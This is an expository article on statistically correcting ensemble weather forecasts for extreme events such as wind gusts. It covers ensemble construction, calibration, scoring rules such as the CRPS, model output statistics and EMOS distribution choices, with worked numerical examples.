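# Statistical post-processing of weather forecasts for extreme events and the calibration of their probabilities

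## Ensemble weather forecasts and why their probabilities need correcting

Statistical post-processing corrects weather-model output using relationships learned from past forecasts and the observations that followed them. Weather services use it for everyday temperature and wind as well as for dangerous weather. Extremes are harder to handle because forecasters usually need a probability, such as the chance that the afternoon's strongest gust will exceed 30 m/s in a particular town, and any archive holds few such events to learn from.

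Wind gusts, which do most of the damage in winter storms, are a good example of the difficulty. *Forecasting wind gusts in winter storms using a calibrated convection-permitting ensemble* (Pantillon, Lerch and colleagues, 2018) calls these storms the most important natural hazard in central Europe. One storm, Kyrill in January 2007, cost insurers about 2 billion euros.

### From a model run to a probability

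*Statistical post processing of extreme weather forecasts* (Velthoen, 2022) describes how a numerical weather model computes the future state of the atmosphere from an estimate of its present state. This estimate, called the analysis, combines the latest forecast with observations from ground stations, balloons, radar and satellites. The model then approximately solves the equations for air flow and heat on a grid in latitude, longitude, height and time. The grid is too coarse to represent processes smaller than a grid box, so the model estimates their effects with simplified formulas called parametrisations. Both the analysis and the parametrisations introduce errors. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, a slight error in the analysis can lead to quite different weather in the forecast a few days ahead.

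An ensemble is a set of runs with different starting states or model settings, and the differences between the runs represent the uncertainty. *IFS Documentation* (2026), the manual for the forecasting model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), describes how the centre builds one of the best-known global ensembles. Twice a day, the centre runs 50 perturbed members and one unperturbed member out to 15 days. To vary the starting state, it repeats the analysis 50 times with random noise added to the observations, in proportion to each observation's estimated error. Because tests showed that this alone did not sample the initial uncertainty reliably, the centre also adds combinations of "singular vectors", the patterns of initial error that would grow fastest over the next 48 hours. During the run, another scheme randomly varies 27 elements of the parametrisations.

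Regional ensembles can be quite different. The German one that Pantillon and colleagues studied ran on a 2.8 km grid and had 20 members, made by pairing each of four global models with each of five sets of physical settings.

The raw probability of an event is the fraction of ensemble members that forecast it. If 5 of 50 members have a gust above 25 m/s, the raw probability is 10%. This treats the members as equally likely draws from the distribution of what may happen, which is only roughly true. The state of the ECMWF model has about a billion dimensions, and nobody knows the distribution of the initial errors well enough to define a random sample from it. A small random sample would also be hard to trust. If its members stayed close together, the weather might be predictable, or the perturbations might have missed the directions in which errors were growing. Singular vectors reduce that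 risk, but part of the perturbation then comes from a hand-picked set of directions.

### Why gusts are hard to forecast

The World Meteorological Organization's catalogue of observed variables defines a wind gust as the highest 3-second running average of wind speed over the observing period. Air moving at 25 m/s covers 75 metres in 3 seconds, far less than the roughly 9 km grid spacing that ECMWF reports for its physics-based ensemble.

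The weather systems that produce gusts are larger than the gusts, but often too small for a forecast model's grid to resolve. In *Current gust forecasting techniques, developments and challenges*, Sheridan (2018) puts small convective showers at 1 to 4 km across and the largest turbulent eddies near the ground at about 1 km. Sting jets, which are narrow streams of air that descend inside some violent cyclones, measure 30 to 50 km.

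So the model has to infer the gust from coarser quantities. The chapter on turbulence in ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* gives the formula:

gust = F₁₀ + 7.2 · u* · f + 0.3 · max(0, U₈₅₀ − U₉₅₀)

F₁₀ is the model's wind speed at 10 metres. The friction velocity u* measures how strongly the surface drags on the air, and f is a stability factor that equals 1 in stable air and grows when the ground heats the air above it. The last term applies only where the model has deep convection, and adds 30% of the amount by which the wind at the 850 hPa pressure level (roughly 1.5 km up) exceeds the wind at 950 hPa (roughly 500 m). With a 10-metre wind of 12 m/s, a friction velocity of 0.8 m/s and f = 1, the gust is 12 + 5.8 = 17.8 m/s. Deep convection with a wind difference of 10 m/s between the two levels would raise it to 20.8 m/s.

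With the factor 7.2, the actual gust has a 50% chance of exceeding the calculated one. Each member therefore gives roughly the median gust for its own conditions, and actual gusts vary randomly around that value. The spread between members does not include this random variation.

ECMWF calls the turbulence term inadequate for gusts from strong convection, which is why the convective term exists. Large errors still occur with that term included. For a convective storm in Moscow on 29 May, ECMWF slides give forecast gusts of 65–70 km/h and observed gusts of about 110 km/h.

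A finer grid does not always make forecasts more accurate. Sheridan describes a cold-air outbreak west of Shetland in December 2011 in which the British 1.5 km model forecast gusts that were too strong. The model had begun to resolve the convective downdraughts, but the gust formula also added an allowance for them, so their effect was counted twice. Reruns on finer grids, down to 200 metres, produced even stronger gusts.

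Forecasts also differ from observations because a station measures the wind at one point, which WMO rules put in open terrain, while a grid box may average over forest, town and hills whose roughness slows the model's wind. ECMWF partly corrects for this. Over rough land, it takes the wind from 40 metres up, where the surface matters less, and converts it to a 10-metre wind as if over open grassland. A general rule like this can't account for the particular ridge or row of trees next to a station. *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts* (Schulz and Lerch, 2021) follows the usual practice and compares 175 German stations with the nearest grid point of the regional ensemble. Some of the mismatch in such a comparison comes from comparing a point with an area, and no improvement in the weather model will remove it entirely.

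### Bias, spread and the number of members

Bias is a systematic error in one direction, such as gusts that are on average 2 m/s too weak at a given station. Underdispersion is an ensemble spread that is too small relative to the ensemble's errors. Both matter far more in the tail of a distribution than in its middle. Suppose the true distribution of a day's peak gust is normal, with a mean of 20 m/s and a standard deviation of 4 m/s. The chance of passing 28 m/s is then 2.3%. A very large ensemble with the right spread but a mean 2 m/s too low gives 0.6%. One with the right mean but half the spread gives the correct 50% chance of passing 20 m/s, but only a 0.003% chance of passing 28 m/s, which is too small by a factor of about 700.

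Real forecast errors vary with the weather situation. Pantillon and colleagues found that the German ensemble overestimated gusts in two cases of convection along a front and underestimated them in a rare storm with a possible sting jet. A single correction for the average error cannot fix both. The spread is not always too small, either. In its May 2026 model upgrade, ECMWF deliberately reduced the ensemble's spread in 10-metre wind because, according to its newsletter, there were signs of excessive near-surface wind speeds among the members. Such upgrades can make an old correction obsolete, so ECMWF also produces reforecasts, running the current model version with 11 members for dates in the past 20 years to show that version's errors.

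Even with a perfect model, a 50-member ensemble would be too small to estimate the probability of a rare event accurately. Suppose an event has a true probability of 1 in 1,000 and the members are independent draws from the true distribution. The chance that no member shows the event, making the raw probability zero, is 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%. In the remaining cases the raw probability is at least 2%, or at least twenty times the true value. The raw probabilities are right on average over many forecasts, but each one is wrong because 50 members allow no value between 0 and 2%. A forecaster would need about 3,000 members to have a 95% chance of seeing the event even once.

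A count of zero does not show whether an event is very unlikely or impossible, and the difference matters to a user deciding whether to close a bridge.

### Calibration, sharpness and scores

The usual remedy is to replace the list of members with a predictive distribution, which is a probability distribution F for the future observation Y. F(t) is the forecast probability that Y will be at most t, so the probability of exceeding any threshold t is 1 − F(t), even if t is above the highest member. When that probability is small, its accuracy depends on the shape of the distribution's tail, and 50 members give very little information about that shape.

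A good predictive distribution F is calibrated and sharp. Calibration, also called reliability, means that events "declared to have probability p occur with relative frequency p" (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004, *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*). For a whole distribution, the observation should look like a random draw from F. Sharpness is how concentrated F is. It depends only on the forecasts, while judging calibration also requires the observations.

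Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful for warnings. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) gives an example in which each day has a state μ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome is normal with mean μ and variance 1. One forecaster knows μ and issues exactly that distribution. Another ignores μ and always issues the long-run distribution, with mean 0 and variance 2. The second forecaster gives a 7.9% chance of an outcome above 2 every day, and over the years the event does occur on 7.9% of days. The first gives 31% on days with μ = 1.5 and 0.1% on days with μ = −1, and these probabilities also match how often the event occurs on such days, so only the first forecaster could support a warning.

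Gneiting and colleagues therefore aimed to make predictive distributions as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. Calibration comes first because an underdispersed ensemble is sharp but wrong. The group conjectured, in loose terms, that this aim is equivalent to seeking the ideal forecast, and showed that several common notions of calibration are too weak for the conjecture to hold. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) proves a related result under a stricter notion, autocalibration, which requires that whenever a given distribution is forecast, the outcomes follow that distribution. Among autocalibrated forecasts, the sharpest also has the lowest expected loss.

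Comparing forecasts requires a number that takes both properties into account. A scoring rule gives each pair of forecast and outcome a score. It is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the distribution the forecaster believes in, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat scores as rewards, but weather forecasters mostly use them as penalties, so that lower is better.

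Some scores that look reasonable fail this test. One example is a penalty equal to the absolute difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10% expects a penalty of 0.18 for saying 10% and only 0.10 for saying 0%. Under this score, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by saying 0% for any event they believe is less than 50% likely.

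Squaring the difference cures this. The Brier score for a threshold t is

BS = (p − o)²

where p = 1 − F(t) is the forecast probability of an exceedance and o is the outcome. If 5 of 50 members exceed 25 m/s, then p = 0.1. The score is 0.81 if the exceedance happens and 0.01 if it does not. With one exceedance in ten such forecasts the average is (0.81 + 9 × 0.01)/10 = 0.09, against 0.10 for a forecaster who said zero every time.

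The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, adds up the Brier score over all thresholds z:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here y is the observation, and the term 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 when y is at most z and 0 otherwise. For an ensemble, the integral reduces to the average distance between the members and the observation, minus half the average distance between two members (counting every ordered pair, and each member with itself). For example, if three members forecast gusts of 18, 20 and 25 m/s and the observed gust is 24 m/s, the distances to the observation are 6, 4 and 1 m/s, which average 3.67 m/s. The average distance between members is 28/9, or 3.11 m/s, and half of that is 1.56 m/s, so the CRPS is 3.67 − 1.56 = 2.11 m/s.

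For a single forecast without any spread, the CRPS equals the absolute error. A forecaster who had issued only the ensemble mean, 21 m/s, would have scored 3 m/s, so in this case the spread improved the score.

Researchers often convert such averages into a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's average score to that of a reference forecast. A skill score of 0.2 means the forecast's average score is 20% lower than the reference forecast's. Gneiting and Raftery warn against comparing scores from different sets of situations, because some places and seasons are easier to forecast than others.

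### What counts as extreme

The simplest way to define an extreme event is by a fixed warning level, such as a gust speed of 30 m/s. This level is easy to communicate and the same everywhere, but an exposed mountain station may exceed it many times a year and a sheltered valley station hardly ever.

People build for the local climate, so a gust that is routine on the coast can do harm inland. Pantillon and colleagues therefore ranked storms by how far each station's daily peak gust exceeded its own 98th percentile, which it passes on about seven days a year. Their index cubes the relative excess, so a gust 40% above the local level counts eight times as much as one 20% above it.

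Record-breaking events are even rarer than days above a local 98th percentile. Velthoen gives July 2019, when temperatures in the Netherlands exceeded 40 °C, as an example of an extreme. An archive contains many days above the 98th percentile but none beyond the existing record, so any probability of breaking that record has to be extrapolated.

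## Estimating the distribution of observations given the forecast

Let f be a forecast and y the observation that followed it. The forecast can be a single number, such as the ensemble-mean gust, or a list of model variables. The joint distribution p(f, y) gives the probability of each combination of forecast and observation, and an archive of past pairs is a sample from it.

Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*, factored this distribution in two ways. Their calibration-refinement factorisation is

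p(f, y) = p(y | f) · p(f)

where p(y | f) is the distribution of observations on days with forecast f, and p(f) is the frequency of that forecast. Their likelihood-base rate factorisation is

p(f, y) = p(f | y) · p(y)

where p(f | y) is the distribution of the forecasts that preceded an observation y, and p(y) is the climatological distribution of the observations.

Confusing p(y | f) with p(f | y) causes large errors when events are rare. Suppose a station has gusts above 25 m/s on 20 of 1,000 days, and the model forecasts such gusts on 40 days, including 16 of those 20. The model forecast 80% of the events, which is a probability from p(f | y). Someone who has just received a forecast of gusts above 25 m/s needs p(y | f), which gives a probability of 40% because such gusts occurred on 16 of the 40 days with that forecast.

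That probability also depends on the base rate. At a sheltered station with only 4 such days in 1,000, if a model had the same hit rate and the same 2.4% rate of false alarms on other days, about 12% of its forecasts of the event would be correct.

Brown (2002), in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, describes probability forecasts of aircraft icing near large US cities, issued by two experienced forecasters. Their forecasts for the next 1 to 8 hours separated the two cases fairly well, averaging 66% when icing occurred and 37% when it did not. But they averaged 46% overall, and icing occurred only 35% of the time. The outlooks for 12 to 18 hours ahead averaged 52%, which matched the observed frequency, but they separated the cases less well, averaging 59% when icing occurred and 45% when it did not. Someone with an archive of past forecasts and observations could lower the short-range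 probabilities to match the observed frequencies, but relabelling the outlooks could not make them better at telling icing from no icing.

Post-processing estimates p(y | f), the distribution of the observation y given the forecast f, and uses the estimate as the predictive distribution for a new forecast. The true p(y | f) is calibrated. Among days when it gives a 10% probability of exceeding a threshold, f may vary, but each value of f leads to an exceedance 10% of the time, so the days as a group do too. According to *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017), a prediction is calibrated if and only if it is the conditional expectation of the outcome given some set of information. An estimate from a finite archive can only approximate the true p(y | f), so it may not be exactly calibrated.

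### Shrinkage in a Gaussian example

When f and y are jointly normal, y given f is also normal, and linear regression gives its mean. In the form that Tippett (2010), in *Constructing Probability Forecasts*, uses for seasonal forecasting, the formulas are

mean = μ_y + ρ(σ_y/σ_f)(f − μ_f)

variance = (1 − ρ²)σ_y²

Here ρ is the correlation between forecast and observation, and μ and σ are the climatological means and standard deviations. If both variables have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the conditional mean is ρf and the conditional standard deviation is √(1 − ρ²).

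With a correlation of 0.7, a forecast of +3 implies a mean observation of 2.1 and a standard deviation of 0.71. The value 3 lies 1.26 standard deviations above that mean, so the chance of exceeding it is about 10%, compared with 0.13% from climatology alone. The forecast raises the probability almost 80-fold, though an observation that high is still unlikely.

In more familiar units, suppose daily peak gusts average 15 m/s with a standard deviation of 5 m/s. A forecast of 30 m/s then means about 25.5 m/s, give or take 3.6 m/s. (Real gusts are skewed, so the exact numbers would differ.)

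This pull towards the long-run average is called shrinkage towards climatology. It arises because a forecast can reach +3 either when the weather is that extreme or when an error has pushed the forecast up. Moderate weather is far more common than extreme weather, so the days with a forecast of +3 include many moderate days with large positive errors.

The German weather service, DWD, sees the same pattern in its regional ensemble. *Statistical postprocessing of ensemble forecasts for severe weather at Deutscher Wetterdienst* (Hess, 2020) found that the raw ensemble mean was too high when it forecast strong gusts. After regression on six years of data, the average observation was close to the forecast at every speed. In data from May to July that were kept out of the fitting, this was also true up to about 20 m/s, but those months provide little evidence about winter storms.

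How much to shrink a forecast depends on the factor ρσ_y/σ_f, where ρ is the correlation between forecasts and observations, and σ_f and σ_y are their standard deviations. For a single model run that varies as much as the real weather, σ_f = σ_y and the factor is ρ. An ensemble mean varies less because averaging the members removes some of the unpredictable variation. If its standard deviation is 0.7 times that of the observations and its correlation with them is 0.7, the factor is 1 and it needs no shrinkage.

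Skipping this step and adding random errors of the right size to the forecast can overestimate the probability of an extreme. In the example, the errors y − f have a standard deviation of 0.77. A bell curve of that width centred on +3 gives a 50% chance of exceeding 3, five times the correct value. Applied every day, the method would forecast exceedances of 3 more than six times as often as they occur. *Bayesian model averaging's problematic treatment of extreme weather* (Bishop and Shanley, 2008) used idealised experiments to show that "dressing" methods, which centre such curves on the ensemble members, are prone to unreliable probabilities for extremes, and linked the failure to this centring.

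The regression also occurs in the other direction. When the *observation* is +3, the average forecast is only 2.1. Someone who looked only at past disasters would conclude that the model's forecasts were too low and raise them, although its high forecasts are already too high. Friederichs (2016), in *Prediction and verification of extremes*, marks this way of selecting cases as wrong.

### Calibration and information

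Forecasts usually become less accurate further ahead, and the correlation falls. For a forecast of +3, the Gaussian formulas give:

| Correlation | Mean observation | Standard deviation | Chance of exceeding 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.44 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.71 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.87 | 4% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.4% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.13% |

The distribution in every row is calibrated, including the last row, where the forecast contains no information about the observation. In that row, p(y | f) equals p(y), so the user gets the climatological distribution every day. A forecaster therefore can't use calibration to decide which variables to use.

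In principle, adding variables never makes a forecast worse. *The role of the information set for forecasting* (2014) proves that an ideal forecast made with more information has a better expected score, unless the extra information leaves the forecast unchanged. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) similarly argues that a variable helps only as far as it adds information about the outcome. A second wind variable that nearly duplicates one already in the regression adds very little.

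The model's own gust at the nearest grid point is a fairly minor predictor of the highest gust in an hour. According to Hess, it has about 9% of the total weight in the DWD equations, compared with 36% for a statistical forecast of the mean wind and 12% for the statistical gust forecast for the previous hour. The latest observation is also very useful for the first four to six hours.

Extra information can also reveal errors in a forecast that looked calibrated. Suppose half the days with a forecast of +3 have deep convection, and the observation exceeds 3 on 17% of the days with convection and 3% of the days without it. A 10% probability of exceeding 3 is correct given f alone, but it is too low for the days with convection and too high for the rest. For this reason, *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) defines calibration relative to a stated set of information. Autocalibration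 is the case where that set contains only the forecast.

Each added predictor requires data to estimate its effect. DWD has more than 300 candidate predictors, and testing each at the conventional 5% significance level would select about 15 useless ones by chance. DWD therefore uses a significance level of 0.18 divided by the number of candidates and allows at most 10 predictors per equation. For event probabilities, Hess adds a rule of thumb of at least ten observed events per predictor, so 30 storms would support only three predictors.

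### Model output statistics

Weather services estimated p(y | f) long before they had ensembles. In *Post-Processing Weather Prediction Model Output in the United States National Weather Service*, Dallavalle (2020) traces the method, soon called model output statistics (MOS), to a 1968 conference paper by Bob Glahn and Dale Lowry. By February 1969 the US weather service was issuing MOS rain probabilities for the eastern states, and in January 1972 a MOS product for the whole contiguous United States replaced one that forecasters had made by judgement.

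Glahn and Lowry published the defining paper on MOS that December. NOAA's *What is MOS?* quotes their definition, in which MOS uses statistics to relate a predictand (the quantity to forecast, here y) to "variables forecast by a numerical model".

An earlier approach, "perfect prog", related local weather to the *observed* state of the atmosphere, then applied that relation to the model's forecast as if the forecast were perfect. A relation fitted this way does not account for the model's errors, so it cannot shrink the forecast as those errors grow. MOS takes the errors into account by fitting the relation to the forecasts themselves. However, Dallavalle reports that in early tests on maximum temperature, MOS was about as accurate as perfect prog and less accurate than the official forecasts.

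Glahn (2020) recalls in *Operational NWP Postprocessing* that the term "postprocessing" came into use some three decades after MOS. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2005) then presented the ensemble version, EMOS, as a variant of the regression used in MOS.

### Training data

In the Gaussian example, a daily forecast exceeds +3 about four times in eight years, so estimating the 10% probability by direct count would need far more data. The estimate instead comes almost entirely from ordinary days, and it assumes that the same line and spread apply to extreme forecasts.

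One way to get more cases is to pool stations. The early MOS developers considered about 200 cases enough to fit wind equations for a single station. They had too few cases for rain probabilities and low cloud, so they combined all stations in one equation. They also separated April–September data from October–March data. This let the relation differ by season but roughly halved each sample, and the temperature forecasts still had monthly biases. Adding a sine and a cosine of the day of the year as predictors removed most of those biases.

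DWD pools more data for rarer events. It normally fits a separate equation for each station, but for rare events it groups stations into nine climatic zones. Even a zone can lack events above the highest gust threshold, which is 38.6 m/s. In one zone in the north German plain, the strongest gust in the training data is 25.4 m/s. For the strongest gusts, DWD therefore pools all stations and forecast runs, which gives more than 130 events above 38.6 m/s in six years. These events come mainly from coasts and mountains, and one storm can produce many of them, so the number of independent cases is much smaller.

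This pooling assumes that a given local gust forecast implies the same chance of an exceedance on the plain as on a mountain. The local forecast accounts for some differences between stations, but the assumption is hardest to check at the calm stations, where DWD needs it most, because they have recorded no exceedances. Pooled probabilities can also be calibrated over all stations together but miscalibrated at each one, like the 10% forecast that ignored convection.

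Training only on storms changes the base rate. At the station with 20 events in 1,000 days, keeping all 20 event days and a random tenth of the rest would leave 16 correct forecasts of the event and about 2.4 false alarms, so the estimated probability after such a forecast would be 87% instead of 40%. Hess warns that a variable strongly associated with severe gusts among the selected storms may also be high on calm days that the sample leaves out, in which case a regression that uses it will forecast too many storms.

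Reforecasts lengthen the archive without mixing model versions, but ECMWF's have only 11 members, against 50 in the operational ensemble. If half the variance of the weather is predictable and the ensemble is perfect apart from its limited size, the correct regression slope is 0.92 for the mean of 11 members and 0.98 for the mean of 50. A correction fitted to the reforecasts would therefore shrink the operational forecast slightly too far toward the climatological mean, unless the developer adjusts for the difference in ensemble size.

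A regression with many predictors can fit its training data well by chance, so its developer has to test it on other data. In cross-validation, the developer divides the archive into parts, fits the regression to all but one, forecasts the part left out, and repeats this for each part. For gusts, the parts should be whole years or at least whole storms. Assigning hours or stations at random would put the same storm in both the training and test data and make the forecasts look better than they are. The developer also has to choose the predictors again each time, because a choice made with the full archive has already used the test data.

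### When the learned relation stops holding

All this assumes that future forecasts will have the same kinds of errors as past ones. Glahn warned in his 1968 description of MOS that the model "should have undergone little change" during the archive period and should still be essentially the same when the equations are used.

Upgrading the weather model can improve the raw forecasts but make the post-processed ones worse. If the old model's gusts were 2 m/s too weak, the regression adds 2 m/s, which makes the gusts too strong by that amount if the new model doesn't have the bias. Hess notes that regressions with many predictors are more vulnerable than simple ones, because they also correct errors that depend on other weather variables. One remedy is to add a predictor equal to 1 before the upgrade and 0 after it. This handles a jump in the average error but not a change in errors that occur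 only in certain weather.

In May 2018, DWD refined its regional model's grid from 2.8 to 2.2 km and updated the terrain. DWD could produce only one year of reforecasts with the new ensemble. Adding that year to the older archive, with the extra predictor, brought only insignificant improvements over training on the old version alone. Hess concludes that for rare events a long record matters more than an unchanged model. That seems reasonable for this upgrade, but a change to the gust formula itself could cause larger errors.

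The observations can also change, for example when a station gets a new instrument or becomes automatic. The regression is then predicting a slightly different quantity, even if the model hasn't changed.

Climate change is a slower problem, and the forecast itself accounts for part of it. If the climate warms by 1 °C and the model reproduces the warming perfectly, a regression with a slope of 0.7 raises its predictions by only 0.7 °C, because it still shrinks them towards the old average. Its predictions become 0.3 °C too cold. The effect on extremes is larger than this suggests. In the standardised example, a shift of half a standard deviation in the climate raises the true chance of exceeding 3, after a forecast of +3, from 10% to 15%, while the old regression still gives 10%. Marginal calibration, as defined by Gneiting and colleagues, also depends on a stable climate, because it requires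 the average forecast distribution to match a long-run distribution of observations.

The regression still produces an answer for forecasts outside the training range, but the data do not support extending the line that far. In the Gaussian example, a forecast of +5 gives a mean of 3.5 and the usual standard deviation of 0.71, even if the archive has no forecast above +4. A very high forecast can come from a model error that does not appear on ordinary days, as with the British model that counted convective downdraughts twice near Shetland. The correct shrinkage could be much stronger than the archive suggests for such a forecast, or weaker for a storm that the model represents well.

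## Predictive distributions from the ensemble mean and spread

Ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) is a regression that turns each ensemble forecast into a full predictive distribution. The simplest version uses only the ensemble mean m and the ensemble variance s². The developer chooses a family of distributions, such as the normal, and sets its location and variance with two formulas:

location = a + b·m

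variance = c + d·s²

An ordinary regression uses the first formula with a constant variance. The second formula lets the uncertainty change from day to day with the ensemble's spread.

The coefficients a and b correct the mean. With a = 1 and b = 0.95, a forecast of 10 m/s becomes 10.5, a forecast of 20 is unchanged, and a forecast of 30 becomes 29.5. The coefficient c is the variance that remains when all members agree. For gusts, it includes the random variation around each member's calculated gust and the mismatch between a station and a grid box. The coefficient d scales the ensemble variance. If errors are no larger on days with a large spread, the fitted d is close to zero and every day gets about the same variance.

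Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues introduced the method in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, where they corrected 48-hour forecasts from a five-member University of Washington ensemble. Between January and June 2000, the ensemble variance had a correlation of 0.33 with the squared error of the pressure forecasts. In one 40-day training period the correlation was only 0.11, and the fitted coefficient on the ensemble variance, d, was 0.00.

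Their version had a separate coefficient b for each member, because the members started from different weather centres' analyses. Using only the ensemble mean made the scores up to 7% worse. But three members started from American analyses and produced nearly the same forecasts. One of them got a coefficient of −0.16, so a higher pressure in that member lowered the final forecast. Setting negative coefficients to zero and refitting removed two of the three members, and the forecasts were just as good. The perturbed members of the ECMWF ensemble are interchangeable, so a single coefficient for their mean is enough.

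### A forecast of 21 m/s

Suppose the ensemble forecasts a mean peak gust of 21 m/s with a standard deviation of 1.5 m/s, and the warning threshold is 25 m/s. A normal curve with this mean and spread gives a 0.4% chance of exceeding the threshold. With a = 1, b = 0.95, c = 4 and d = 1.5, EMOS gives

location = 1 + 0.95 × 21 = 20.95 m/s

variance = 4 + 1.5 × 1.5² = 7.375 m²/s²

The standard deviation is now 2.72 m/s. The chance of exceeding a threshold t is 1 − Φ((t − location)/standard deviation), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The threshold of 25 m/s lies 1.49 standard deviations above the location, so the chance of exceeding it is 6.8%.

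The probability rises about 18-fold although the location falls slightly, so the whole increase comes from the larger variance. The ensemble's spread still affects the probability, which, with the same mean, would be 2.6% for an ensemble standard deviation of 0.5 m/s and 17% for one of 3 m/s.

EMOS can also narrow a forecast. For one pressure forecast at Hope Airport in British Columbia, the five ensemble members ranged from 1003.7 to 1016.8 millibars, while the comparable EMOS interval ran from 1007.3 to 1011.9. Gneiting and colleagues found this narrowing in about 28% of their pressure forecasts.

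### Fitting the coefficients

To fit the coefficients, a computer starts from a guess and calculates the resulting EMOS distribution for each past forecast. It scores these distributions against the observations, then adjusts the coefficients until the average score stops improving.

Developers mostly use one of two scores. Maximum likelihood estimation minimises the logarithmic score, −log f(y), where f(y) is the forecast probability density at the observation y. Minimum CRPS estimation minimises the CRPS, which for a normal distribution with location μ and standard deviation σ is

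CRPS = σ · {z · [2Φ(z) − 1] + 2φ(z) − 1/√π}, with z = (y − μ)/σ

Here φ is the standard normal density. For large errors, the CRPS grows in proportion to the error, while the logarithmic score grows with the square of the error. If the gust in the example reached 30 m/s, the CRPS would be 8.2 m/s for the raw curve and 7.5 m/s for the EMOS curve, and the logarithmic scores would be 19.3 and 7.5, respectively. A few such misses can therefore push a likelihood fit towards a larger variance on every day.

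In the Washington temperature forecasts, intervals that should have contained 66.7% of the observations contained 72.7% after a likelihood fit and 68.6% after a CRPS fit. The likelihood intervals were 9% wider. Many later studies of wind and temperature have used CRPS fits.

The original study refitted the coefficients every day to the most recent forecasts. The pressure forecasts improved sharply as the training period grew to 30 days and slowly got worse beyond 45 days, presumably because the model's biases change with the season. A short training period lets the coefficients adapt quickly, but it may contain no storms.

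### Truncated normal and log-normal distributions

A normal distribution is a reasonable first choice for temperature and pressure, but it allows negative wind speeds. With a location of 2 m/s and a standard deviation of 2 m/s, it puts 16% of the probability below zero. The truncated normal distribution removes the part below zero and rescales the rest so that the total probability is 1. For the 21 m/s forecast, the removed part is negligible, so the upper tail is practically the same as that of a normal distribution.

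In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the wind speed is normal, which gives a heavier upper tail. Baran and Lerch, in *Log-normal distribution based EMOS models for probabilistic wind speed forecasting*, apply the two EMOS formulas to its mean M and variance V, then convert them into the location and standard deviation of the logarithm:

μ = log(M²/√(V + M²))

σ = √log(1 + V/M²)

In the example, μ is 3.034 and σ is 0.129, which gives a 7.6% chance of exceeding 25 m/s, compared with 6.8% from the truncated normal.

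They also tested a regime-switching model, which uses the truncated normal when the ensemble median is low and the log-normal when it is high. For ECMWF forecasts at 228 German stations, the threshold was 8 m/s, and the log-normal applied to about 14% of cases. The log-normal was fitted only to past cases with forecasts above that threshold. Selecting cases by forecast doesn't distort the probabilities as selecting observed storms would, because the model estimates the distribution of observations given the forecast.

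A fixed switch point can become outdated when the ensemble changes. Baran and Lerch (2015), in *Mixture EMOS model for calibrating ensemble forecasts of wind speed*, replaced it with a weighted average of the two densities and fitted the weight and all the other coefficients together. The table gives the results for the German stations from May 2010 to April 2011, in m/s. The last two columns show the part of the CRPS from thresholds above 12 m/s and above 15 m/s, which is roughly the 99th percentile of the observations.

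| Forecast | CRPS | Part above 12 m/s | Part above 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 1.263 | 0.113 | 0.043 |
| Truncated normal | 1.045 | 0.110 | 0.042 |
| Log-normal | 1.037 | 0.109 | 0.042 |
| Regime-switching | 1.033 | 0.103 | 0.039 |
| Mixture (CRPS fit) | 1.030 | 0.106 | 0.041 |

The truncated normal lowers the overall CRPS by 17%, but lowers the part of the score for winds above 15 m/s by only about 2%. Regime-switching lowers that part by about 9%. Lerch and Thorarinsdottir (2013), in *Comparison of nonhomogeneous regression models for probabilistic wind speed forecasting*, had also found the highest upper-tail skill with regime-switching, using a generalised extreme value distribution for the windier cases. These forecasts were for the day's highest hourly reading of the 10-minute mean wind, so the results may not apply to gusts.

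The mixture was better calibrated overall. A statistical test rejected the calibration of the truncated normal, log-normal and regime-switching models in every random subsample of 2,500 German forecasts. It rejected the mixture in 68% of subsamples after a CRPS fit and in 25% after a likelihood fit. The weights from the two fits were almost uncorrelated (0.06), although the fits had nearly equal scores. The data evidently do little to determine how much weight the heavier-tailed component should have.

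The choice of family made little difference to the overall CRPS in the other two data sets, an eight-member ensemble for the north-western United States and an 11-member ensemble for ten Hungarian cities. The four EMOS versions differed by less than 1% in each.

A larger test reversed the German ranking. Baran, Szokol and Szabó (2020), in *Truncated generalized extreme value distribution based EMOS model*, used four years of ECMWF forecasts for 1,059 stations in Europe and Asia. The log-normal had the worst CRPS of the families they compared, and the truncated normal had the best scores for high winds from the fourth day onwards. However, the thresholds for high winds were only 6, 7 and 9 m/s, and they also fitted each station separately. It's hard to tell which of these differences caused the reversal, but a heavier tail is not always better.

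### One fit for all stations or one for each

A regional fit estimates one set of coefficients from all stations' data, while a local fit estimates a separate set for each station from that station's data alone.

Regional fits can hide large local errors. Suppose the forecasts in the 21 m/s example are 2 m/s too low at half the stations and 2 m/s too high at the other half, and the correct variance at each station is 1.5·s². A single location formula can't correct both groups, so the regional fit adds the squared bias, 4 m²/s², to the variance. It gives every station a 6.8% chance of exceeding 25 m/s. The correct chances are 13% where the forecasts are too low and 0.05% where they are too high. These average 6.6%, so the regional forecasts would look almost perfectly calibrated across all stations.

 

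Local fits avoid this bias but have more sampling error. With 80 independent days of data from a normal distribution, an estimated standard deviation has a relative standard error of 1/√(2 × 80), or about 8%. Autocorrelation between days makes the error larger. If the true standard deviation is 2.72 m/s, an estimate 8% too low gives a 0.015% chance of exceeding 30 m/s, and one 8% too high gives 0.10%. At 25 m/s the same errors give 5.3% and 8.3%, so the relative effect of sampling error is much larger in the far tail.

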